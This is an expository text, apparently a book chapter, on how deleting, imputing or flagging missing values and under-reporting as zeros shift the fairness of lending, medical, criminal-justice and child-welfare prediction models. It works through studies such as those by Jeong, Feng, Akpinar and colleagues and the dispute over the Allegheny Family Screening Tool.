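Even a good prediction of a missing value is an average over people with similar records, so imputed values cluster near the middle. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, simulated data in which half the values of a variable were missing and the other variables predicted it only weakly. In the full data, 10 percent of the values were above the 90th percentile. After regression imputation, the share fell to 5.4 percent when values were missing completely at random. The recorded half alone accounts for about 5 percentage points of that, so fewer than one in a hundred imputed values were above the cutoff. The share fell to 3.9 percent when people with high values of a related variable had more missing values. When the other variables were strong predictors, the shares stayed near 9 percent.

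Van Buuren did not compare groups, but filling in missing values can affect groups unequally when one has more missing data. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients whose blood sugar is above a fixed level that 10 percent of patients exceed. In a group with complete records, 10 percent qualify. In an equally sick group with half its results missing at random, only about 5 percent may qualify if the hospital fills the blanks with weak predictions, because these rarely include extreme values. If an agency were instead investigating people with high values, the same effect would lead it to select fewer people from the group with missing data.

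Adding random noise to each prediction brought the share above the cutoff back to about 10 percent but doubled the average squared error, from 0.40 to 0.80. Noise restores the right number of extreme values but does not assign them to the right people. That suits a researcher who wants accurate population statistics, but in a hospital, two patients with identical records could receive different care. Jeanselme and colleagues' version of multiple imputation reduces this randomness by filling each blank ten times and averaging the resulting predictions, but an average of ten plausible scores is again less extreme than a score based on a known value.

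### When training and use fill blanks differently

Jeong and colleagues' Theorem 2, given earlier, bounds the harm from filling in missing values differently in training and in use. Changing the imputation rule alters only records with missing values, so a group's average loss can change by at most the largest loss on one person, times the share of the group with missing values, times d, the mismatch between the two sets of filled-in records.

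The bound is loose when blanks are filled with a constant. Suppose the lender fills blanks with 42 in training but later uses the mean of its new applicants, 39. No record filled with 39 is the same as one filled with 42, so d equals 1 in both groups. With gaps in 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and a largest loss of 1, the difference between the groups could grow by as much as 0.5. The limit would also be 0.5 if the new figure were 41.9, though that would change few decisions. The actual effect on decisions depends on whether the change moves applicants across a cutoff. If the lender requires an income of 40, moving from 42 to 39 turns approval into refusal for 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B.

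### Why no imputation rule works for every model

Jeong and colleagues call an imputation rule conformal for a family of models if at least one model in the family, using the filled-in data, is both accurate (its error is at most δ) and nearly equal in its treatment of the groups (their losses differ by less than ε). Their Theorem 3 states that, for any δ and ε below one half, there are data and two families of models for which no single rule is conformal for both.

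In the proof, one feature is 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, and a second feature is missing for everyone. All of group A would repay and none of group B would. A model in the first family uses only the recorded feature and predicts repayment when that feature reaches some cutoff. It is wrong about group B if the cutoff is 0 and wrong about everyone if the cutoff is higher. Imputation cannot help, because it changes only the other feature. A model in the second family applies a cutoff to the feature that was missing, and its predictions are perfect if the imputation rule enters 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

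This result is weaker than the theorem seems to imply, because one of the two families predicts poorly under every imputation rule. The result becomes stronger if the first family instead predicts repayment when the imputed feature is at or below a cutoff. That family then predicts perfectly if group A receives 0 and group B receives 1, while the other family needs the opposite, so no single rule suits both. The example is still artificial, because the predictions depend entirely on a feature that nobody has recorded, and it does not show how often real models conflict in this way.

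Jeong and colleagues found some evidence that the better way to fill in missing values depends on the fairness algorithm and the dataset. They removed values from the Adult data and from COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants in which the label is rearrest within two years. In COMPAS, for example, they deleted the number of prior offences for 40 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of White defendants. On the Adult data, one fairness algorithm did clearly better with mean imputation than with nearest-neighbour imputation, while a second did slightly better with nearest neighbours. On COMPAS, the second algorithm did much better with the mean. The researchers chose rates of missing data that produced a clear disparity before any correction, so their results illustrate the problem but don't measure how large it usually is.

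*The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Caton and colleagues removed between 1 and 10 percent of values completely at random from three datasets and tried various imputation methods. The effect of a method on fairness consistently depended on the learning algorithm, while the percentage missing made no significant difference within that range. Bhatti and colleagues caution that the study pooled its three datasets before presenting the results, which could hide differences between them.

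### Deletion compared with imputation

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used six datasets with naturally occurring missing values and compared groups by two attributes in each, such as race and sex. They measured the difference between the groups in the share with the favourable outcome. In the Adult data, where that outcome is an income above $50,000, the share was higher for men than for women by 19.5 percentage points in all the records, 11.2 points in the incomplete ones and 19.9 points in the complete ones. The difference was smaller in the incomplete records in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

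The researchers take this as a reason to keep incomplete records. Bhatti and colleagues object that incomplete records may just contain more people with poor prospects from both groups. If 4 percent of men and 2 percent of women in a set of records have high incomes, the difference is only 2 percentage points, but women are still half as likely as men to have a high income.

Keeping incomplete records instead of deleting them made little difference to decision trees, which can use such records directly. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained trees on 75 percent of the Adult data and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The average difference between men's and women's predicted rates was 18.7 points for trees trained on all records and 18.9 points after deletion, with a spread of about 0.7 points between runs. Accuracy was 85.0 percent in both cases. Only 7.4 percent of records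 were incomplete, so deleting them could do little harm.

They then filled the blanks with means or modes and trained six kinds of model. Imputation usually made the models more accurate than deletion did, but it also widened the difference between groups. The main exception was random forests, which combine many decision trees. Imputation made them more accurate without widening the difference.

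Bhatti and colleagues also found that deletion was most often the fairest method on average, and that mode or nearest-neighbour imputation was the least fair. They started with complete versions of the German credit (1,000 people), COMPAS (7,214) and Adult (45,222) datasets, and created gaps at a rate of 50 percent in features that strongly predicted the outcome. They compared deletion with mode, regression and nearest-neighbour imputation, using four kinds of model, and measured fairness by differences in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates.

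The method of handling missing values had a statistically significant effect on fairness in 13 of 18 combinations of dataset, group attribute and fairness measure, and the type of model did in 16. Random forests were the fairest on average, and logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, was the least fair.

Deletion can look fair partly because it can make a model worse. A model that gives everybody the same prediction has no difference in selection rates. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained trees on small random samples of complete records, each the same size as the set of incomplete ones. Only the amount of data changed, but averaged over the 12 comparisons, accuracy fell from 77 to 71 percent and the difference between groups fell from 20 to 16 points. The same effect could also explain Bhatti and colleagues' results for German credit, the smallest dataset,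 where the fairer combinations of method and model tended to be less accurate. It does not explain their results for Adult and COMPAS, where they found no clear trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Another reason is how Bhatti and colleagues created the gaps, which were haphazard, depended on the group attribute, or depended on the missing value itself. They do not describe any gaps directly caused by the outcome, as when a lender chases documents only after a default. Deletion therefore had a good chance of leaving the relation between features and outcome nearly intact, while mode imputation gave many different people the same value. The experiment is a fair test of training on such data, but it provides little evidence about gaps caused by the outcome, for which deletion is most dangerous. The test data were also complete, so the results do not cover applicants who leave something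 blank.

### Whether the cause of the gaps matters

Bhatti and colleagues conclude that whether gaps are MCAR, MAR or MNAR makes no significant difference to fairness, but their tests show an effect in 4 of the 18 combinations, three of them in the Adult data. Wang and Singh (2021), in *Analyzing the impact of missing values and selection bias on fairness*, found a much larger effect. They generated data on 5,000 invented people and removed one feature for about a fifth of them. A logistic regression then predicted who should receive a favourable outcome, such as a loan. The table gives the model's accuracy and the lower group selection rate divided by the higher one, where 1 means equal rates.

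| Gaps | Accuracy | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 0.90 |
| MCAR | 75.5% | 0.89 |
| MAR | 75.6% | 0.75 |
| MNAR | 75.9% | 0.66 |

When values were missing not at random (MNAR), the model's rejection rate rose from 31 to 35 percent for qualified women and fell from 26 to 22 percent for qualified men. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed either change.

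The two studies handled missing values differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Wang and Singh kept "missing" as its own category instead of deleting records or imputing values, so the model could use a blank as a clue. If one group has more blanks, that clue partly reveals who belongs to the group. Deletion removes the clue, and imputation hides it among ordinary values. Bhatti and colleagues also note that Wang and Singh do not specify how they generated each kind of missing data, so the size of the effect may be specific to Wang and Singh's data.

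Wang and Singh propose giving incomplete records less weight in training, as a compromise between deleting them and trusting them fully. They first sort records by group and outcome. In their example, 600 of the 1,500 people in the disadvantaged group with a good outcome have incomplete records. Each incomplete record gets a weight of 0.6, the share of these 1,500 records that are complete, and each complete record gets 1/0.6, or 1.67. On both real and synthetic data with MAR gaps, this improved fairness by 5 to 20 percent once more than about 5 to 10 percent of records had gaps, and accuracy fell by less than 4 percent.

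Part of that improvement may come from how the weights change the size of each group, rather than from the quality of the records. The weights of the 1,500 people add up to 1,860, so the method counts them as 24 percent more people than there are. The disadvantaged people with a bad outcome, who have fewer gaps, gain only 9 percent. Overall, the weights shrink the difference between the groups' rates of good outcomes from 22.5 to 19.0 percentage points before any model is trained. If the gaps had been concentrated among disadvantaged people with bad outcomes instead, the same formula could have widened the difference.

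### Equal accuracy, different patients overlooked

Deletion is rarely practical for patients already in hospital, because almost none of them have had every test. Jeanselme and colleagues therefore compared only imputation methods on their intensive-care records. They used the latest laboratory results from each patient's first day to predict death within the following week. They then assumed the hospital could give priority care to the 30 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted how many of the patients who died were outside that group.

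Filling blanks with the overall mean gave an AUC of 0.745. Using separate means for Black and other patients, which was meant to respect differences between the groups, gave 0.744. Although the methods were nearly equal by this standard measure, the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among other patients when it used the overall mean, and a larger share when it used separate means. The test set contained only about 3,600 patients, and these rates depend on the few who died, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

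No single method worked best for every group. Of all the methods tested, multiple imputation that accounted for group membership and marked the filled-in values left the smallest difference in AUC between Black patients and others, but the largest difference between publicly and privately insured patients.

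## Using the gap itself as a predictor

Imputation hides which values were missing, but a missing value can itself help predict an outcome. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who considers a patient's risk of heart disease low and so does not measure their cholesterol. A patient with no cholesterol result may then be at lower risk than one with a good result. Gaps are informative when people with a missing value have the outcome more or less often than people with otherwise identical records.

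In medical records, the timing and frequency of tests can indicate how ill a patient is. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 272 common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For many of them, the time staff ordered the test predicted death within three years better than the result did. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones.

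A missing value can also be a bad sign. *MIASurviveMTP* (Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues, 2025) predicted which injured patients needing large blood transfusions would die within six hours. Height was an important predictor, probably because staff are less likely to measure it accurately when a patient is in critical condition.

### How a model can use a blank

The simplest method adds a missingness indicator, an input that equals 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. Suppose a lender's scoring formula adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income, fills blanks with 0, and adds 60 points when the indicator equals 1. An applicant who leaves her income blank then gets the same 60 points as someone who earns $30,000. In general, if the coefficients of income and the indicator are w and b, a blank counts as an income of b/w. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*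 (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) therefore describes the method as learning the formula together with an imputation value, the value that replaces a blank.

The learned value doesn't have to resemble anyone's income, because the algorithm fits it to predict repayment. If people who leave the box blank default more often than the poorest people who fill it in, b can be negative, in which case a blank counts as a negative income.

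A missing-value indicator shifts the score by a fixed amount but cannot change how much the other features count. Feng and colleagues also tried a formula in which indicators can change those weights, so that a lender might give more weight to rent payments when income is missing. With 100 features, 20 of which have gaps, this adds nearly 2,000 inputs.

A developer can instead train separate models for different patterns of gaps. Ten features can produce 1,024 patterns, most of them too rare to train a model on, so Feng and colleagues group the patterns into clusters. Their algorithm splits a cluster only if the split improves predictions and leaves enough people from each group on both sides. They tested it on 2,400 simulated people for whom a high value of one feature predicted opposite outcomes depending on whether a second feature was missing. Separate models were almost perfectly accurate,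 while a single model with an indicator did much worse. The algorithm found fewer useful splits in real data. In the US survey of high-school students described earlier, it produced an average of 2.5 clusters when each had to contain at least 500 students, and 1.3 when the minimum was 4,000.

Decision trees can handle blanks without any added input. A tree might split applicants by whether their income is above or below a cutoff. During training, the algorithm also chooses which side to put people with no recorded income on, or it can separate them from everyone else. XGBoost, a popular program that builds many trees, works this way. In *Imputation for prediction* (2024), when half the values were missing and XGBoost had no missingness indicators, it did better with its own handling of blanks than with any of the imputation methods tested.

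That study found that indicators generally improved predictions even when values were missing completely at random (MCAR). One likely reason is that indicators let the model treat a filled-in value differently from a real one. But in *The Missing Indicator Method*, Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022) found that a large number of uninformative indicators can lead a model to fit chance patterns, although they proved that such indicators do not hurt linear models when there is enough data. They recommend adding indicators only for features whose gaps are informative.

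### What imputing first can cost

Feng and colleagues proved that imputation can destroy information that no later step can recover. Their Theorem 1 concerns a single feature with a limited set of possible values and a model that must satisfy equalized odds to within some tolerance. For any tolerance and any number a below one third, there is a population in which the best model trained on imputed data is less accurate, by at least a, than the best model that can see the gaps. In that population,

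I(M; Y) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a),

where I(M; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing whether the value is missing reduces uncertainty about the label. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 0.47 bits when a is 0.1, 0.72 bits when a is 0.2 and 0.88 bits when a is 0.3. The loss of accuracy therefore grows with the information in the gaps.

The proof constructs such a population, for example one of 1,000 borrowers of whom 200 default, so that a is 0.2. All 200 defaulters lack the feature, while 400 repayers have the value 0 and 400 have the value 1. A model that predicts default when the feature is blank and repayment otherwise is always right, in every group. If the lender instead fills each blank with 1, 600 borrowers have that value, and 400 of them repaid. The most accurate model then predicts repayment for everyone and is right about 80 percent of them. Filling in 0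 gives the same result. More data would not help, because the defaulters' records are now identical to those of half the repayers.

The theorem shows that such populations exist, but not that they are common, and in the example the gaps reveal the label completely. It also concerns accuracy more than fairness. After imputation, every model in the example has the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, so equalized odds still holds, but the overall share of wrong predictions can differ. Suppose 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of an equally large group default. Predicting repayment for everyone is then wrong for about 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, although each of these errors results in an approved loan.

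The proof also requires the filled-in value to be one that real people have. A model could use an impossible value, such as −1, as an indicator that data is missing. It may also be able to do this with ordinary imputed values. Cobler-Lichter and colleagues deliberately left out indicators and filled numerical blanks with the median. When they filled in random heights, weights and temperatures instead, the AUC of their model for newly arrived patients fell from 0.901 to 0.870. The original model had probably used some of the filled-in values as indicators, though noise in the random values may explain part of the drop.

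### Experiments on real data

Feng and colleagues combined their methods with existing fairness algorithms and compared how accurate the resulting models were at a given difference in error rates between groups. In 4,206 COMPAS records, they deleted the number of prior offences in three ways. Indicators did about as well as imputation when the number was missing for 20 percent of all defendants, and when it was missing for 10 percent of women and 40 percent of men. Indicators did clearly better, mainly in accuracy, when it was missing for 10 percent of defendants who were not rearrested and 40 percent of those who were. Results for 11,996 people in a newer version of the Adult data followed the same pattern. The advantage in the third case is unsurprising, since the researchers had used the outcome to decide which values to delete.

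The high-school survey is a better test because its gaps arose naturally. With one fairness algorithm, indicators were only marginally better than imputation. Letting the other coefficients change gave the highest accuracy but a larger difference between groups. With a second algorithm, indicators, changing coefficients and clustering all did better than imputation. Indicators also helped with three of four further algorithms. Feng and colleagues conclude that keeping information about the gaps consistently improves both fairness and accuracy, but their results show little benefit when the gaps are poor predictors of the outcome.

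Jeong and colleagues built a fairness requirement into the decision trees themselves. Their algorithm, Fair MIP Forest, chooses the feature and cutoff at each split, the branch for blanks and the final predictions all at once, so as to minimize

prediction error + λ × difference between groups,

where a larger λ gives more weight to fairness. Finding the best possible tree takes a long time, so the algorithm stops after 60 seconds, trains 30 such trees on small batches of records, and takes a majority vote. The researchers compared it with three fairness algorithms that used mean or nearest-neighbour imputation.

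| Dataset | Missing values | Difference measured | Result for Fair MIP Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prior offences: 40% of Black and 10% of White defendants; sex: 60% and 20% | False negative rates | More accurate than all three rivals at the same difference |
| Adult | Marital status: 40% of men; weekly hours: 30% of men; race: 20% of everyone | False positive rates | Tied for best with one rival that used mean imputation |
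| High-school survey | Natural gaps | False negative rates | More accurate at larger differences, but one rival reached a smaller difference, about 1 percentage point |

The experiment did not include a version of Fair MIP Forest trained on imputed data, so some of the method's advantage may come from the vote among its 30 trees or the way it optimizes them rather than from how it handles missing values.

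### When a shared indicator penalizes the wrong people

An indicator can also make decisions worse for a group whose gaps have a different cause. Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups, and 100 in group A and 400 in group B have no payslip on file. Most of the 100 in group A had lost their jobs, and 40 percent of them defaulted. Most of the 400 in group B had steady work that paid in cash, and 15 percent of them defaulted. In total, 100 of the 500 people without a payslip defaulted, 40 from A and 60 from B. A model with one indicator for both groups therefore gives everyone without a payslip a default risk of 20 percent.

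Suppose new applicants resemble these borrowers and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 18 percent. It then refuses every applicant from group B who has no payslip, even though their default rate as a group is below the cutoff. Suppose also that 10 percent of people with payslips default in each group, so the lender approves them all. The table compares the shared indicator with two alternatives for 1,000 applicants from each group.

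| Treatment of a missing payslip | Repayers refused, group A | Repayers refused, group B | Defaulters without payslips approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (everyone scores 12.5%) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One indicator for both groups | 60 | 340 | 0 |
| Separate indicator for each group | 60 | 0 | 60 |

With the shared indicator, the lender refuses 7 percent of the people in group A who would have repaid and 39 percent of those in group B. It also makes less money than it would with separate indicators. A cutoff of 18 percent makes sense if one default costs as much as the profit on about 4.6 good loans. At that ratio, compared with ignoring the blank, the shared indicator gains the lender the profit on 56 good loans, and separate indicators gain it the profit on 122.

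Separate indicators require the lender to use group membership in its decisions, which the law may forbid. Recording why the payslip is missing could have much the same effect, since the model could then distinguish cash workers from people who had lost their jobs. A fairness algorithm of the kind Feng and colleagues used could also limit the difference in error rates, but training it requires data on each person's group.

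### Blanks that reveal group membership

In this example, group B makes up half of all applicants but 80 percent of those without a payslip. A model that never sees the group attribute can therefore use the blank to guess it. Suppose instead that 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B default, whether or not they have a payslip. Then 90 of the 500 people without payslips default, or 18 percent, compared with 210 of the 1,500 people with payslips, or 14 percent. The model would estimate the risk of everyone without a payslip as 4 percentage points higher than that of people with one, although a missing payslip doesn't help predict a person's risk once her group is known. This may be why selection rates moved apart in Wang and Singh's experiment.

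A lender that knows which group each past borrower belonged to can check whether the blank predicts default within each group. In the example with cash workers, people without payslips default more often than others in both groups, although the difference is much larger in group A. If the blank doesn't predict default within groups, the lender can remove the indicator without losing any legitimate accuracy. But the model may still pick out filled-in values, so the lender also needs to check that removing the indicator has changed the model's scores.

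### When recording practices change

An indicator is useful only while blanks keep the same meaning. Groenwold showed this with 20,000 simulated patients, about half of whom lacked a measurement. The measurement was missing more often for low-risk patients, partly because of an unrecorded risk factor. A model with an indicator had an AUC of 0.699 on new patients with the same pattern of gaps, compared with 0.663 for a model trained and tested on complete data. When the gaps became random, its AUC fell to 0.541, little better than guessing. When every patient had the measurement, its AUC was 0.663, but it overstated risk by 10 percentage points on average.

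The model itself can cause such a change. Once doctors learn that an unmeasured cholesterol level lowers a patient's predicted risk, they may order the test for different patients. The meaning of a blank can also differ between places, and *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* warns that these models may not transfer to settings with different rules for measurement. If one hospital's doctors skip a test for healthy patients, a model trained there will learn to associate a blank with low risk. At a hospital where poor patients skip the test because of its cost, the same model will underestimate their risk and could deny them extra care.

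Cobler-Lichter and colleagues left indicators out of their model for this reason. For example, a hospital might start copying patients' heights from earlier visits or driving licences, and a model that used missing heights as a predictor would then fail without anyone noticing.

Leaving out missing indicators can also weaken predictions. When the gaps stayed informative in Groenwold's simulation, multiple imputation had an AUC of 0.622, well below the indicator model's 0.699. Its AUC was 0.663 when the gaps became random. Groenwold suggests that doctors are more likely to keep the same habits if a model runs inside the record system and only flags high-risk patients, because the doctors may not know which inputs it uses. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* reports that experts still disagree about using indicators in clinical prediction, and that models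 which use them need constant monitoring and revision.

### People who choose what to withhold

Applicants can also decide what to leave blank. If a lender fills in every missing income as $42,000, anyone who earns less can improve their score by leaving it blank. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem with four credit datasets. The researchers balanced each dataset so that guessing would be right half the time, and removed 20 percent of the values at random. They tested models on applicants who reported everything they had, and on applicants who knew the model and hid whatever would have led to a refusal.

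| Dataset | Imputation, honest applicants | Imputation, strategic applicants | Model that removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The percentages are accuracies for versions of logistic regression that sort numerical features into bands. The model in the last column can only add points for a recorded fact and gives none for a blank, so hiding a fact cannot raise anyone's score. Real applicants rarely know a lender's model this well, so the losses in practice are probably smaller.

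According to a standard argument in economics, applicants should no longer benefit from withholding information once a lender takes the omission into account. Suppose equal numbers of applicants earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand dollars, and all of them can prove it. If nobody states an income, the lender assumes the average, 30. Applicants who earn 40 or 50 then gain by showing their payslips. The average among the rest is 20, so those who earn 30 show theirs too. The average then falls to 15, so those who earn 20 do the same. Only the lowest earners still withhold their income, and the lender can correctly treat a missing income as 10 thousand dollars.

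The argument fails if some people cannot prove their income. Suppose there are 100 applicants at each of the five levels, plus 100 who earn 30 on average but are paid in cash and have no payslips. If everyone with a payslip who earns 20 or more shows it, the applicants who leave their income blank are the 100 lowest earners and the 100 cash workers. Their average income is 20. The lender then underestimates the cash workers' incomes by 10 on average, because it cannot tell them apart from the low earners who withhold their payslips. To remove every reason to withhold a payslip, it would have to treat a blank as an income of 10, which would underestimate the cash workers' incomes by 20 on average.

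People can also withhold information because they fear discrimination, as Bhatti and colleagues note, and not because their income is low. A lender that treats missing information as a sign of higher risk then penalizes people for trying to protect themselves.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if a lender approved people who supplied nothing, everyone could get a loan by supplying nothing. But a lender can offer more than one way to qualify. The researchers proved that any model which gives applicants no reason to hide facts is equivalent to a set of models that each require particular facts, with every applicant receiving the most favourable decision from the set. One model might require payslips and another bank statements, so a cash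 worker could qualify without a payslip. Applicants with poor payslips could also submit only bank statements, so the lender would have to set the standard for that model with them in mind.

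## Missing information recorded as zero

Deletion, imputation and missingness indicators work only if the developer knows which values are missing, and many administrative databases do not mark them. Suppose a welfare agency counts each person's past episodes of mental health treatment by adding up the claims that public insurance paid. The database then records 0 both for a woman whose employer's insurance covered ten episodes and for a woman who never had treatment. This is under-reporting, in which missing information appears as an ordinary value, usually zero.

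An agency that searches such a database for blanks will find none, so it has no incomplete rows to delete or values to fill in, and a missingness indicator would equal 0 for everyone. The absent data are usually missing not at random (MNAR), because whether a treatment appears depends on who paid for it, which the database often does not record. The Florida hospital network described earlier had the same problem with diagnoses that other providers had made.

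### Equal risk, unequal records

Suppose an agency has files on 1,000 people with public insurance and 1,000 with private insurance. In each group, 200 people have a history of mental health treatment. Of these, 30 percent will have a crisis within a year, compared with 10 percent of everyone else, so each group will have 140 crises. The agency's files contain all 200 histories for the publicly insured group but only 100 of the 200 for the privately insured group. The table shows what happens if the agency flags everyone with a recorded history.

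| | Publicly insured | Privately insured |
|---|---|---|
| People with a treatment history | 200 | 200 |
| Histories in the files | 200 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 57% | 79% |
| Crisis rate among people with no recorded history | 10.0% | 12.2% |

The agency flags twice as many publicly insured people as privately insured people, although the groups are equally at risk. If a flag leads to an investigation, the agency investigates 140 publicly insured people and 70 privately insured people who would have had no crisis. If a flag leads to an offer of help, the agency overlooks 110 privately insured people and 80 publicly insured people who will have a crisis.

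### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-known dispute over under-reporting concerns a child welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. The tool produces a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the score uses more than 100 factors for each child. The data came from 21 sources, including jail bookings and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. Medicaid pays for most of this treatment, according to the department's *Publicly Funded Behavioral Health Services* (2025).

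The political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018), who criticized the tool in her book *Automating Inequality*, argues that the county has data only on families who use public services, not on those who pay for private help. In her view, this gives poor and working-class families higher scores and exposes them to more scrutiny, which makes the system unjust and discriminatory. Erin Dalton, who directed the county's data analysis office, told Eubanks in an interview, "We definitely oversample the poor," but added that the data could still help protect children.

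Allegheny County replied in January 2018, arguing in part that public benefits such as food and cash assistance do not always count against a family. Its Department of Human Services repeated the argument in 2019. For 45 percent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without them. Eubanks answered that benefits must then raise the scores of the other 55 percent. This does not quite follow, since benefits might leave some scores unchanged, and neither figure measures how far the scores moved. The exchange also did not address the absence of private records. A model can lower a family's score for receiving food assistance and still raise it for a mother's publicly funded addiction treatment, while having no data on another mother's private treatment.

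The county argued more broadly, in the department's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), that people should compare the tool with the decisions it was meant to improve. Staff already looked up the same records by hand, so their judgments were open to the same errors and biases, and the county considered the tool more accurate. This is a reason to prefer the tool to unaided staff, but in making this argument the county accepted that the records are biased. A Stanford University evaluation found that the gap in case-opening rates between Black and white children narrowed after the county introduced the tool. The county's summary of that evaluation does not compare families by income or insurance.

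When the county had only demographic facts about everyone involved in a report, the tool gave no score. This happened with about 10 percent of reports in April 2017. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff investigated 23 percent of reports without a score and 41 percent of all reports. Some of that difference may reflect less serious allegations in the reports without a score.

Version 2 of the tool, which replaced the first in late 2018, left out public benefits data and most mental health and addiction records but kept child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records. The county dropped the benefits data because its current data no longer matched the historical data behind the first model, and the health records because the system for classifying diagnoses had changed. Eubanks had also asked the county to publish the model's weights, because outsiders cannot tell whether a given record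 raises or lowers a score without them. The department's methodology report for Version 2, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), has an appendix listing the variables that carry weight.

### What false zeros do to a model

Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, examined Eubanks's criticism mathematically. They write the recorded value of a feature as X = Z × R, where Z is the true value and R equals 1 if that value reached the record and 0 if it did not. The developer has X but not R. False zeros distort the model's coefficients in training and later lower or raise the scores of the people whose records contain them.

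The researchers first assume that the outcome depends on a single feature, whose true values have the same distribution in both groups. If q is the share of true values that reached the records, a linear regression multiplies the feature's true coefficient by

Var(Z) / (E[Z²] − q × E[Z]²),

which is never more than 1. In the example above, a treatment history truly adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a crisis, and q is 0.75 because the files contain 300 of the 400 histories. The factor is 0.16 / (0.2 − 0.75 × 0.04), or 0.94, so the model estimates a difference of 18.8 points. The estimate is too low because the people without a recorded history include 100 who had treatment, which raises their average risk from 10 to 11.2 percent.

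This shrinkage is small. In the example, it could never exceed 20 percent, however many histories were missing, and most of the harm comes from false zeros at decision time. The coefficient shrinks much more in training when a feature's true values are far from zero. If people work 40 hours a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10, recording a random 10 percent of them as working no hours cuts the coefficient to 38 percent of its true size.

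When a model has several features, it also moves weight from the under-reported one to others that are correlated with it. Suppose treatment and jail bookings both raise the predicted risk and often occur together. As more treatment histories go missing, the model relies more on bookings. If the under-reported risk factor rarely occurs together with another, the weight on the other falls instead. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of visits to a paediatrician and to an internist, who treats adults. Both can indicate poor health, but few people see both doctors.

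### Which group the model over-selects

The researchers then ask which group is more likely to score above a high cutoff when both have the same true risks. They assume that the features follow a normal distribution and that only one is under-reported. A group whose scores are more spread out has more people above a high cutoff, so the group with more false zeros is over-selected if predictions vary more without the affected feature than with it, and under-selected if they vary less.

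Including feature 1 changes the variance of the predictions by

b₁² Var(Z₁) + 2b₁ Σ bⱼ Cov(Z₁, Zⱼ),

where the b's are the model's coefficients and the sum covers the other features. The first term is always positive. The total can be negative only if the other features tend to cancel out the under-reported one. With two features that have equal coefficients and equal variances, for example, their correlation must be below −0.5. If every coefficient and every correlation is positive, the group with more false zeros is always under-selected at high cutoffs, and the group with fuller records is over-selected. That is the pattern Eubanks described.

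At low cutoffs the results reverse. What counts as a high cutoff depends partly on the feature's average, because a false zero lowers the score as well as changing the spread. The researchers note that agencies can usually act on only a small share of cases, so real cutoffs tend to be well above the average score. The assumption of normality is less realistic, since most people have no jail bookings and no psychiatric admissions. The theory is therefore a guide to what to look for in real data and cannot replace a test.

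### Tests on incomes, defendants and births

Akpinar and colleagues ran such tests on census data from 195,665 Californians and on the COMPAS data about Florida defendants. They replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that were an exact linear function of the features, so they knew the correct answer. They then set 0 to 90 percent of one feature's values to zero in one group at a time, and compared whom the model selected before and after.

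In the census data, where the model predicted income, false zeros in education or weekly working hours always caused the affected group to be under-selected, whether that group was women, men or a racial group. The theory predicts this result because the numerical features were all positively correlated. These are extreme cases, though, and a developer would probably notice a large number of employees with no working hours.

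The number of prior offences in the COMPAS data provides a more realistic test, because many defendants truly have none. The model again under-selected whichever group had the false zeros, and the effect grew with their number. If the police and courts miss more of one group's offences, defendants from the other group will look riskier by comparison.

The third test used real outcomes for 39,365 births in one US county, where Medicaid covered 28 percent of the mothers. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict which children would enter foster care within three years, imitating the model behind Hello Baby, an Allegheny County programme that offers voluntary support to parents of newborns. When they set all mental health and addiction data to zero for mothers without Medicaid, the model selected about 10 percent more Medicaid families and correspondingly fewer other families,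 since the total stayed the same. It also selected Black families somewhat more often, because Black mothers were more likely to have Medicaid.

The researchers expect that a comparison with complete data would show a larger difference than 10 percent, because the county's original data already lacked much of the treatment that private insurance had paid for. The experiment measured only the effect of erasing the private records that remained. In a programme like Hello Baby, over-selection may also benefit families, because it brings them an offer of help.

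### Why the usual remedies fail

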